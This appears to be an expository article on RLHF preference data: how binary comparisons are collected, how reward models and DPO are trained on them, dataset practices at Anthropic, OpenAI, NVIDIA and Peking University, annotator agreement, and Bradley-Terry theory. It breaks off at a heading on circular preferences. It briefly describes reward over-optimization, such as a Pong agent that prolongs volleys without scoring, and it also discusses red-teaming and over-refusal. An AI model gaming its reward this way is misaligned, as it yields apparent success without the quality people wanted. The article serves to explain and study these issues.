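# Binary preference data and reward models for helpful, harmless and honest language models

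## Comparisons, reward models and the three goals

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the text those models write. The judgements are collected as comparisons, in which an annotator, usually a paid contractor, reads a prompt and two responses and picks one. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a 2026 lecture on RLHF, Nathan Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One response is in neat rhyming couplets and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. The other has looser lines and mentions the goldfish's three-second memory and its hope of fresh flakes. The annotator might pick the first.

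The click produces a binary preference label, which records that the annotator chose the first response over the second. The label does not include how much better the first poem was, or whether the annotator chose it for its rhyme, humour or length. The usual reason for asking people to judge is that the task, like writing a goldfish poem, has no answer key.

### From a click to a trained model

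The first of RLHF's three stages is collecting comparisons between responses. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a language model about any task that text can handle. At each of the model's turns, the worker saw two responses, chose one, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons, and the first batch of data contained about 86,000. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI did similar work on InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. Their contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs.

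In the second stage, the developers fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a language model by removing the final layer, which normally produces the next word, and training the network to output one number instead. Training pushes the score of each chosen response above that of the rejected one. It relies on the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the probability of choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores.

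Researchers build reward models because reinforcement learning improves a system by trial and error, over far more trials than any person could judge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed this problem in Atari games and simulated robots. People compared a small sample of the system's behavior, and a reward model trained on their comparisons scored the rest. This cut the amount of human feedback by roughly a factor of a thousand. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour.

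The third stage trains the policy, the language model that will become the assistant. The policy writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. No person reads these responses. Bai and colleagues used about 506,000 prompts at this stage, most of them written by another language model.

A reward model is dependable only for responses that resemble the ones it learned from, and a policy in search of high scores will tend to leave that territory. Christiano and colleagues saw what can follow when they gathered all their comparisons at the start of training. On the game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up volleys that repeated without end. Over-optimization is the general name for training that keeps raising the score while the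 quality people perceive stalls or falls. The usual guard against it is a penalty for moving far from the starting model. In InstructGPT's case the starting model was a version of GPT-3 that had already learned to imitate answers written by contractors. The policy then receives

total reward = r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

where x is the prompt, y the response and r the reward model's score. The policy gives the response with probability π(y | x), the starting model with probability π₀(y | x), and β sets the weight of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Hence the name KL penalty.

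The best possible policy under this rule multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. If two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, this policy gives the higher-scoring response about 2.7 times as often as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as often when β is 0.1. The choice of β varies a good deal in practice. Bai and colleagues set it at 0.001, so the penalty typically took less than a tenth of a point off the score, and they suspected that they could have done without it. Their main remedy was to collect fresh comparisons from their newest policies about once a week and retrain.

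The method worked well enough that others adopted it. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### Later methods and current practice

The formula for the ideal policy can also be solved for the score. A response's score equals β times the logarithm of π/π₀, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, because only the difference between their scores matters. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used this in *Direct Preference Optimization* to remove the need for a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the policy itself on the same pairs, raising the probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one. The adjustments are largest for pairs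 that the policy currently puts in the wrong order. The KL penalty remains implicit in the ratio to the starting model, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat the three-stage method at summarizing and at answering single questions.

DPO is much simpler to run, but Rafailov and colleagues describe it as equivalent to fitting a Bradley-Terry model in different variables, so it can't recover information that the labels leave out. If annotators choose longer answers because they look thorough, a policy trained by DPO can learn that preference as readily as a reward model can. DPO differs in the third stage because, in its basic form, it learns from a fixed set of responses and doesn't search for new ones that score highly, so the failures that come from that search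 may differ too.

Human preferences are now one of several sources of training signal. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation, as of September 2025, for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The survey describes a growing reliance on model-generated data, including Constitutional AI, in which a model judges responses by written principles. Where a program can check the result, as with mathematical answers or code, developers can reward correctness directly. Lambert sees the place of preferences where no such check exists, such as in choosing the kinder tone, the clearer explanation or the better of two poems. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3, and in similar terms for Claude 4 in May 2025, still lists choosing between model outputs among the tasks of its data workers, and Lambert puts a typical contract for human data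 at around half a million dollars. Chalkidis found no figures for the amount of human preference data behind recent GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so outsiders cannot tell how large the human share is. By Lambert's account, almost everyone who trains on preferences still reduces them to pairs of chosen and rejected responses, and developers now build some of those pairs automatically.

### Why comparisons and not ratings

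Developers could instead ask people to score each answer, for example out of ten, and Bai and colleagues note that Google's LaMDA project collected such absolute ratings. One reason to prefer comparisons is convenience. People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't have written either. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier to get consistent comparisons from people than consistent scores, and their contractors took only three to five seconds to compare an average pair of video clips.

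They based that last finding on experience and gave no figures for it. What they measured was whether reward models worked better when trained on comparisons or on the true scores, with a program standing in for the human. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the scores there varied widely in scale. On the Atari games, neither kind of data was consistently better. The evidence for comparisons was reasonable, but narrower than their later popularity might suggest, and none of it involved language.

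Psychologists had arrived at the same method long before. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a piece of handwriting. He observed that a person who compares the same two specimens several times does not always give the same verdict. The more consistently a judge prefers one specimen, the further apart the two must be in quality, so a preference of 99 times out of 100 implies a much larger gap than 55 times out of 100. Thurstone converted such proportions into distances by defining his scale so that a judge's impressions of any one specimen form a normal curve around their most common value. In the simplest version of his law, a preference of 76% puts two specimens one unit apart, where a unit is the spread of impressions of a single specimen. He applied the same approach to moral opinion in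 *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, where the specimens were crimes and the quality was their seriousness.

In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version that reward models use. It replaces the normal curve with a very similar one that is easier to compute. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

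Thurstone's law describes a single judge who compares each pair many times. He allowed a group to replace that judge if it was not "split in some curious way" over particular elements of the specimens. The experimenter also had to specify first which attribute the judges would compare. The language model data that Bai and colleagues collected depart from these conditions. Workers judged pairs as they came up in live conversation, and the researchers pooled the choices of many workers and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

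### Helpful, honest and harmless

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed three attributes for a general assistant: it should be helpful, honest and harmless. Chalkidis found these aims in almost every project in the survey, though honesty was often narrowed to truthfulness.

As Askell and colleagues define the terms, a helpful assistant makes a clear attempt to perform the task or answer the question concisely. It asks for details when it needs them and ideally redirects ill-informed requests, for example by suggesting another approach to someone who wants to build a website in assembly language. An honest assistant gives accurate information and expresses the right degree of uncertainty, so that the claims it makes with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. It is also honest about its own abilities and knowledge,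 which takes more than imitating a humble expert. A harmless assistant does not offend or discriminate, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care when its advice could have serious consequences. They add that what counts as harm varies with the people, the culture and the situation.

Askell and colleagues called the three goals "subtle and ambiguous criteria" and expected the best behaviour to involve a compromise between them. They distinguished two sorts of conflict. The first arises with a single person, as when an honest answer will hurt that person's feelings. They argued that such conflicts are only superficial if all three goals are defined in terms of the person's interests, since the goals then become one. Even then, an annotator has to decide whether the kinder or the franker response serves the person better. The second arises between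 people, as when one person wants help with a bomb to use against others. No definition of the goals removes this conflict, because an assistant cannot fully serve two people who want incompatible things.

Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but asked the same workforce to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A contractor who followed both sets of instructions could label the same pair of responses in opposite ways, and the label would not show which instruction applied. Honesty was also difficult to judge, because doing so requires comparing what a model writes with what it believes. They saw no way to find out what a model believes, so they measured whether its statements were true. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness but none specifically for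 honesty. They thought other techniques might work better for honesty than human feedback alone.

A binary preference label records a single choice between two responses that may differ in helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Leaving ties aside, the first response may be better or worse than the second on each goal, which makes eight possible patterns, but the label has only two values. If a careful annotator chose the first response, one can rule out the pattern in which the second was better on all three goals, but little else. A reward model learns from tens of thousands of labels, on prompts where the goals conflict in different ways, and regularities across those labels may separate the goals even though a single label does not. The case for training on binary preferences depends on how well they do so.

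## How people are asked to compare responses

Before an annotator chooses between two responses, a developer decides who writes the prompt, which models answer it and what the annotator should look for. The developer then decides how much of the annotator's judgement to store. Each of these decisions limits what a reward model can learn, but the label does not record them.

The main public example is HH-RLHF, a dataset that Bai and colleagues collected and Anthropic released. "HH" stands for "helpful and harmless". The dataset dates from 2022 and its responses come from models weak by current standards, but researchers still train on it. *Suan* (2026) uses 50,000 of its roughly 160,000 comparisons in experiments on safety training with DPO, and *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses the dataset to train a helpful assistant.

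### Where the prompts come from

In HH-RLHF, the person who wrote the prompt also judged the answers, so the judge knew what the request meant. For InstructGPT, OpenAI took most of its prompts from customers who were trying out earlier versions of the model, with a cap of 200 per customer, and asked contractors to infer what each customer had wanted. Those prompts were closer to real use, but a contractor could misread the customer's intention, and the label wouldn't show the mistake.

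Other developers use language models to write prompts. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety dataset from Peking University with 166,800 comparisons. Language models wrote 77.6% of its prompts, instructed to produce questions that break a given safety rule at three levels of severity. The method covers 19 categories of harm, including some that might rarely come up in ordinary conversation, but it shows little about how people phrase such requests or how often they make them.

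A gap in the prompts can't be repaired later. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents 40,476 comparisons that the chip company NVIDIA collected on prompts from real conversations with chatbots. Annotators had to skip any request for unsafe content or for medical, legal or financial advice, even in fiction, so they would have skipped a novelist's question about a hero who builds a makeshift bomb. They also skipped questions about the assistant's own identity and characteristics. The guidelines asked annotators to flag unwarranted refusals, so training on the data can make a model less likely to decline ordinary requests, but it can teach the model almost nothing about when to decline dangerous ones.

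### Which models supply the responses

Bai and colleagues collected HH-RLHF in three batches, using better models as they went. Nearly all the models had 52 billion parameters. Some workers asked the models for help, and others red-teamed them, which means trying to provoke bad behavior.

| Batch | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A language model trained to act as if it had just read sample conversations with a good assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
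| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, with a reward model picking the best of several attempts, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | A succession of policies trained by RLHF | 22,000 | None |

The online batch is an example of on-policy collection, in which the responses come from the policy that developers are currently training. Bai and colleagues continued their weekly updates for about five weeks. Meta collected comparisons in a similar way for Llama 2, a family of models it released in 2023. It gathered about 1.4 million comparisons in total, in weekly batches, using responses from its latest models.

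In HH-RLHF, only the helpfulness data was kept up to date with responses from newer versions of the policy. About 95% of the red-teaming comparisons come from the earliest model, which had no RLHF training. A reward model trained on the full set therefore learns about helpfulness from answers of widely varying quality, but learns about harm almost entirely from the mistakes of one early model.

Developers also choose how different the two responses should be. Ji and colleagues had a model write ten candidates for the second response, shortlisted the three least similar to the first, and picked one of these after removing garbled text. NVIDIA drew the two responses in each pair from different models in a pool of 17. Very different responses are probably easier to compare, but they give less information about the fine distinctions that matter once a policy is good.

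A few of the HH-RLHF responses were partly written by people. During the online phase, some workers could edit a response, and Anthropic then stored the edited version as chosen and the original as rejected. This affected less than 10% of the online data, and the binary labels don't show which pairs were edited.

### What annotators are told

Bai and colleagues let workers define "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves, hoping that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller set of carefully checked labels. The instructions still told workers to choose the more "helpful and honest" response, to judge the assistant as they would a friend or an expert, and never to reward it for making up facts. In one worked example, a user asks what it costs to fly from Dallas to Atlanta. Quoting a precise price of $317 is a terrible response, because the assistant has no way of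 knowing the price. Saying only that it cannot search the internet is good, and adding a rough estimate is better.

A worker who followed these instructions used a single click to judge both helpfulness and honesty. Honesty may not have counted for much in practice. Bai and colleagues did not expect workers to do much fact-checking, and found that workers often preferred responses with broken web links.

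The instructions also changed partway through the project, when the researchers sent their regular workers a message with more advanced suggestions. One was to ask the assistant nonsense questions, such as why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta, and see whether it objected. Another was to treat factual inaccuracy as a form of harm. A worker who took this advice could then label a response as more harmful because it was less accurate. This is an example of hidden context, the term for anything that influences a label but is not given to the reward model.

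In red-teaming, workers picked the more harmful response, and the conversation continued from that response so that they could fully trick the model. For training, the other response counts as the better one. But once the model has been tricked, both responses may be bad, and the label then identifies the less harmful one without giving any example of a good answer. Bai and colleagues came to think that this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to have workers pick the better response.

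NVIDIA gave its annotators much firmer rules. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) lists four criteria in order of priority: following the instructions in the prompt, correctness, formatting and clarity. Annotators should prefer a response that expresses uncertainty when a question has no definite answer, and the shorter response when two are otherwise tied. Such rules make it more likely that two annotators mean the same thing by "better", but the labels then reflect the company's priorities more than the annotators' own. Those priorities can also change between datasets. The guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference put overall helpfulness first, so merging the two sets combines labels based on slightly different criteria.

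Few of the commercial developers that Chalkidis surveyed specify which goal should take priority when two conflict. When a developer doesn't specify this, the label in such a conflict depends on a rule that outsiders cannot look up.

### One question or two

No pair in HH-RLHF has both a helpfulness label and a harmlessness label, so the data cannot show how often the two disagree.

Ji and colleagues asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately for the same pair of responses. In one of their examples, a user wants to break into a government database and steal classified information, and both responses recommend deceptive emails. The annotators judged the first response more helpful and the second less harmful. A single question would have recorded only one of these judgements. The annotators also made a third, overall choice for each pair, so researchers can compare it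 with the two separate ones. An earlier project that used the same approach, *Safe RLHF* (2023), gives a plainer example, in which one response complies and the other refuses and explains the legal risks. The refusal is rated less harmful but also less helpful.

Separate questions are not always independent, though. In *BeaverTails* (2023), the predecessor of PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, then ranked the responses for helpfulness and for harmlessness. They had to rank every safe response above every unsafe one on harmlessness, so their safety labels already determined many of the harmlessness comparisons.

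Marking each response separately shows whether the preferred response is any good, which a comparison alone cannot show. Meta did this for Llama 2's safety data, leaving out pairs in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one. In 18% of the remaining pairs, only the chosen response was safe. Both responses were safe in 47% and unsafe in 35%. The binary label alone would not distinguish the pairs with two unsafe responses from the others.

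Later users of a dataset can discard the extra detail. For its experiments, *Suan* converts part of PKU-SafeRLHF into ordinary pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses using the dataset's safe and unsafe labels, but not its helpfulness judgements.

### Ties and strength of preference

The HH-RLHF interface had a row of buttons that ran from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with no button for a tie. Workers were instructed to click near the middle if the responses were equally good or equally bad, especially if both had serious problems. Bai and colleagues used the recorded strengths only to drop every comparison with the weakest grade of preference, which tended to remove the cases in which a worker had rejected both responses. They stored the rest as binary labels of equal weight.

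For Llama 2, Meta also required annotators to choose a response, and asked them to rate it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". For HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA offered six grades, three favoring each response, plus an option to declare both responses invalid. NVIDIA deliberately left out a tie option to keep annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look closely at small differences.

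Combining the votes still produced ties in NVIDIA's data. For each pair, NVIDIA averaged the three most similar votes and rounded to the nearest whole number. The result was zero for 22% of pairs, which Wang and colleagues excluded from training. Two votes of "slightly better" for the first response and one for the second also round to zero, so some of the excluded pairs had a two-to-one majority. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 720 pairs from HH-RLHF relabeled by annotators who could state no preference, and they did so 20% of the time. The two figures come from different data, but both suggest that a forced choice hides many pairs that people find hard to separate.

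Ratings of preference strength also depend on who gives them. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators hired through Scale AI mostly reported clear preferences, while those hired through Translated for the multilingual prompts reported weaker ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two companies train their annotators differently, although the multilingual prompts may instead have been easier, which would leave smaller differences between the responses.

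Unlike most datasets, NVIDIA's also includes a sentence or two from annotators explaining each choice. These explanations can show whether a response was preferred for its accuracy or its layout.

### How many people judge each pair

Each HH-RLHF comparison has only one label, from the worker who held the conversation, so the data don't show whether other people would have agreed. To check this, Bai and colleagues had Anthropic researchers label about 320 of the comparisons. The researchers agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

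One way to read that figure is to suppose that every pair has a right answer, and that each person finds it independently with probability p. Two people then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

and this equals 0.63 when p is about 0.75. On those assumptions, roughly one label in four would be wrong. The assumptions are strong, since two people can disagree about a poem without either of them being mistaken. The figure may also be too pessimistic for the dataset as a whole. Bai and colleagues suspected that their sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

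OpenAI reported higher agreement for InstructGPT than Anthropic's 63%. The contractors who produced the training labels agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, which had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening did not obviously make people more consistent. OpenAI's figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's because they measure agreement between contractors and come from different prompts and responses.

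The question people are asked may affect their agreement more than who they are. In *BeaverTails*, an average of 3.34 people labeled each response, and they agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a single response was safe. When the same workforce compared pairs of responses, they agreed only 62.39% of the time on which was more helpful and 60.91% on which was less harmful.

For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues tried to improve consistency by showing annotators GPT-4's recommended labels and analysis. They report 83.8% agreement between crowdworkers and researchers. But people who have read the same recommendation don't judge independently, so part of that agreement may come from shared deference to GPT-4.

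For HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA collected three to five votes per pair and measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. The weighting penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw votes. It rose to 0.843 after NVIDIA kept the three most similar votes on each pair and removed the 10% of pairs where those three still differed widely. Removing pairs with an average vote of zero raised it to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs.

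Filtering like this necessarily raises agreement because it removes disagreement. The final 0.878 measures agreement on the remaining pairs and is weak evidence of how well people agree on a typical pair. NVIDIA used the filter because widely scattered votes leave the true preference uncertain. But scattered votes can also mean that people want different things, and a reward model trained without those pairs can't learn that.

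The more careful procedure may still have been worth the effort. Wang and colleagues cite results on a test of whether reward models can tell a great response from a merely good one. Reward models based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored no more than 60% after training on HH-RLHF, and above 80% after training on HelpSteer2, an earlier release of ratings for the same responses. The two datasets differ in age, response quality and nearly everything else, so the filtering can explain only part of the improvement.

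### Who the annotators are

Bai and colleagues selected workers by how well they wrote. They guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge responses better, and writing was easier to check than judgement. Early on, they found that roughly 20 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, had produced about 80% of the data. They read samples of these people's conversations and kept the best writers. These writers and recruits from the freelancing site Upwork formed a regular group of about 30, which was small given that the researchers hoped to draw on the wisdom of the crowd. Of the 28 regular workers who answered a survey, 19 were white and none was over 54.

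Anthropic also tried having workers review one another's choices, but gave it up. Workers who raised difficult subjects got lower agreement scores because the responses were harder to tell apart. If Anthropic had dismissed people for low agreement, it would have lost some of its most demanding conversations.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, using a test of how well they could spot harmful text and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. Ji and colleagues employed 28 full-time annotators in Beijing. HelpSteer3-Preference drew on more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, and those who judged science or programming answers needed a relevant degree or work experience. An expert can catch an error that a layperson would miss in a fluent answer, so two annotators may make the same choice with quite different knowledge, and a binary label does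 not show who made the choice. For the most recent commercial models, outsiders often cannot find out even in general terms who the annotators were. Chalkidis found few details on how developers select and train annotators, and less disclosure in recent releases than in early ones.

### Comparisons, rankings and ratings

Annotators can also judge more than two responses at a time, or just one. For InstructGPT, OpenAI collected rankings of four to nine responses, each of which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. This is efficient, but the pairs are not independent. An annotator who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C, even if they would not have chosen A over C in a direct comparison. OpenAI found that a reward model overfitted when trained on these pairs as unrelated examples, and fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. OpenAI's contractors also rated each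 response's overall quality from 1 to 7 and flagged problems such as made-up facts, but the reward model was trained only on the rankings.

Dsouza and Kovatchev tested the usual assumption that comparisons are more reliable than ratings. They had 33 graduate students judge the same HH-RLHF material twice, once by rating single responses from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between two. Two students judged each item, and the instructions did not define "quality". Agreement between students was about the same in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the graded comparisons. The pairs with the most disagreement in one format were mostly different from those in the other.

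Dsouza and Kovatchev compared the preferences implied by each student's ratings with the same student's direct choices. The two matched 60% of the time and were opposite 12% of the time. The rest involved a tie in one format or the other. They conclude that ratings and comparisons may measure related but different things. However, some of the mismatch could come from students answering inconsistently, since they did the two tasks at different times and never repeated either one.

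HelpSteer2-Preference reports a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings, against 0.55 between the corresponding scores in the student experiment. Differences in procedure probably explain much of the gap. NVIDIA's annotators rated both responses just before comparing them, and NVIDIA averaged several people's answers, which evens out individual lapses. Comparisons still added some detail, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. A five-point scale is too coarse to register such differences, but unlike a comparison, it records whether both responses were excellent or both were poor.

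## Turning binary labels into a score

After collecting the comparisons, a developer can fit the reward model, which is a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes an embedding, a long list of numbers that depends on all the text up to that point. The new layer multiplies each number in the last token's embedding by a weight and adds the results to get the score. Bai and colleagues took the score at the end of each response, where the embedding can reflect the whole prompt and the whole answer.

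### The loss and its gradient

The Bradley-Terry model connects scores to choices. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, annotators should pick each response half the time. With a score gap of 1, they should choose the higher-scoring response 73.1% of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95.3% of the time. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Bai and colleagues also convert the scores to the Elo scale used for chess ratings, where one point of score is worth about 174 Elo points.

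Training searches for the weights that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For a single comparison, that means minimizing

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and the developer averages this over all the comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences. Logistic regression is a standard way of predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and here the outcome is whether the annotator picked the first response.

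The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap between the chosen and rejected scores is −(1 − σ(gap)). Each training step therefore raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one in proportion to 1 − σ(gap), the model's predicted probability that the annotator would prefer the rejected response.

| Score gap (chosen minus rejected) | Predicted probability of the annotator's choice | Loss | Gradient factor |
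|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | 3.049 | 0.953 |
| −1 | 26.9% | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.049 | 0.047 |

Wang and colleagues list the same losses in their analysis of HelpSteer2-Preference. The values do not depend on whether the annotator's preference was slight or strong. A pair with a gap of −3 produces a gradient on the scores about twenty times as large as a pair with a gap of 3. Training concentrates on the pairs the model still puts in the wrong order, including any whose labels are mistaken.

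Because the score is a weighted sum, the gradient for the weights is this same factor multiplied by the difference between the two embeddings. If an annotator prefers the rhyming goldfish poem to the looser one, the update increases the weight on every feature that the rhyming poem has more of, whether that is rhyme, sentiment or regular line length. Only other comparisons, in which those features don't all favor the same response, can correct the weights.

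### What the scores leave open

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. A developer could add 100 to the score of every goldfish poem, leave the scores for all other prompts alone, and get the same loss. A poem that scores 5 is therefore not necessarily better than a tax explanation that scores 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that developers should judge a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and its effects on a policy, rather than treat the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

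These constants don't change the ideal policy under a KL penalty, because its probabilities are rescaled separately for each prompt. But they can distort comparisons of scores across prompts or networks. For example, a common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty is to train several scoring layers and measure the spread of their scores. Two layers that agree about every choice can still differ by a large constant, which inflates the estimated uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimation methods, counters this with a penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which keeps scores centered around zero. Bai and colleagues similarly shifted the scores of different reward models to the same average before comparing them.

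The labels may also fail to determine the size of a gap. If 100 people judge one pair and 76 choose A, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 76%, at a gap of log(76/24), or about 1.15. If only one person judges the pair, the chosen response's observed share is 100%. No finite gap predicts 100%, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.313 at a gap of 1 to about 0.00005 at a gap of 10. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) raises this as a flaw of binary labels in both DPO and reward modeling, because an annotator who only slightly preferred a response did not mean to report certainty.

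The same problem arises in sport, where a player who has never lost gets an infinite rating. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) discusses two remedies. One is a ridge penalty, which shrinks scores toward zero, and the other is to add imaginary results to the data. If A has beaten B once and each side gets one imaginary win, A has won two games out of three, and the best-fitting gap between their scores is log 2, or about 0.69. A related problem is that the results can't determine how far apart two groups are if they never play each other.

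Each pair in HH-RLHF has a single label, yet reward models trained on it do not produce infinite scores. One reason is that developers stop training early, and Bai and colleagues typically went through the data only once. The network also can't set the score gap for each pair independently. If ten pairs each contain one response that hedges and one that doesn't, and the embeddings differ in about the same way each time, the network must give all ten about the same gap. If annotators chose the hedged response in seven of them, the gap settles near log(7/3), or 0.85.

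The 70% in this example is a frequency across ten different questions, and the network uses it as the probability for each one. Perhaps everyone would want a hedge on seven of those questions and nobody would on the other three. A network that could distinguish the two groups would score the hedged answer much higher than the alternative on the seven and much lower on the three. A predicted probability of 70% therefore reflects both how much people disagree and how well the network can distinguish the questions.

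### What training recovers when the model is wrong

So far the argument has assumed that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula for some set of scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, drop that assumption and begin with the data. Their basic object is the conditional preference distribution. For a given prompt and pair of responses, it is the share of comparisons that favor each one:

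ω(A over B) = P(A chosen, B rejected) / [P(A chosen, B rejected) + P(B chosen, A rejected)]

The probabilities here describe the whole process that generates the data, including the choice of which responses to compare. The distribution exists whether people or machines produce the labels, and whether or not those labels depend on underlying scores.

Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry can represent this distribution only if each response has a positive number h such that the odds of choosing A over B equal h(A)/h(B). The score is then log h. This is a demanding condition. If annotators choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 in both cases, so the odds of choosing A over C must be 2.25, a probability of 69%. Suppose annotators instead choose A over C 90% of the time because the difference between those two is obvious. The majority choices would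 still rank them A, B, C, but no scores could reproduce all three percentages.

The condition always holds when the chosen response comes from one source and the rejected response comes independently from another. Bradley-Terry then fits exactly, and a response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first source to its probability under the second. Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong departures from independence as a warning sign, for instance when someone makes the chosen response by editing the rejected one. A small part of HH-RLHF consists of such pairs. Bradley-Terry can still fit without independence, because the right odds can arise in other ways.

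When no scores fit people's choices exactly, training still finds the closest Bradley-Terry approximation. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the expected loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true and predicted shares of choices. Pairs that appear more often in the data count for more in this average, so the result depends partly on which pairs the developer collected.

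They checked this on artificial data by distorting a set of preferences so that no scores could fit them exactly, while leaving the closest approximation unchanged. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to about 131,000, the learned scores approached that approximation on both the original and the distorted data. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the original preferences, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the distorted ones. More labels of the same kind cannot remove the error caused by using the wrong formula.

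### How much data it takes

How quickly training gets the order of responses right depends on the margin and connectivity of the data. The margin is the gap between two responses' true scores. When it is large, a moderate error in the estimated scores does not reverse the order. Connectivity measures how well the training pairs can be used to tell apart scoring rules that differ on the test responses. If two rules give the same results on every training pair but different results on the test responses, the data can't be used to choose between them, and connectivity is zero.

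Choosing pairs can involve a trade-off. In artificial experiments, Pukdee and colleagues varied how good the rejected responses were. Connectivity was low when those responses were either very bad or very good, and accuracy was poor whenever connectivity was low. But when margins were too small, improving connectivity did not improve accuracy.

They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose set of prompts and responses with ratings from language models.

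| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (Reddit discussions) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two safety-focused datasets have low connectivity to the general test prompts, and the models trained on them did worst. This fits the theory, but four datasets are too few to establish it, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite much lower connectivity. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with that model. If the margins are average gaps on the Bradley-Terry scale, they correspond to near-certain predictions, yet the models were wrong about a fifth to a quarter of the time. One would expect this when training on single labels widens the gaps and little limits their size.

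### Preferences that go in a circle

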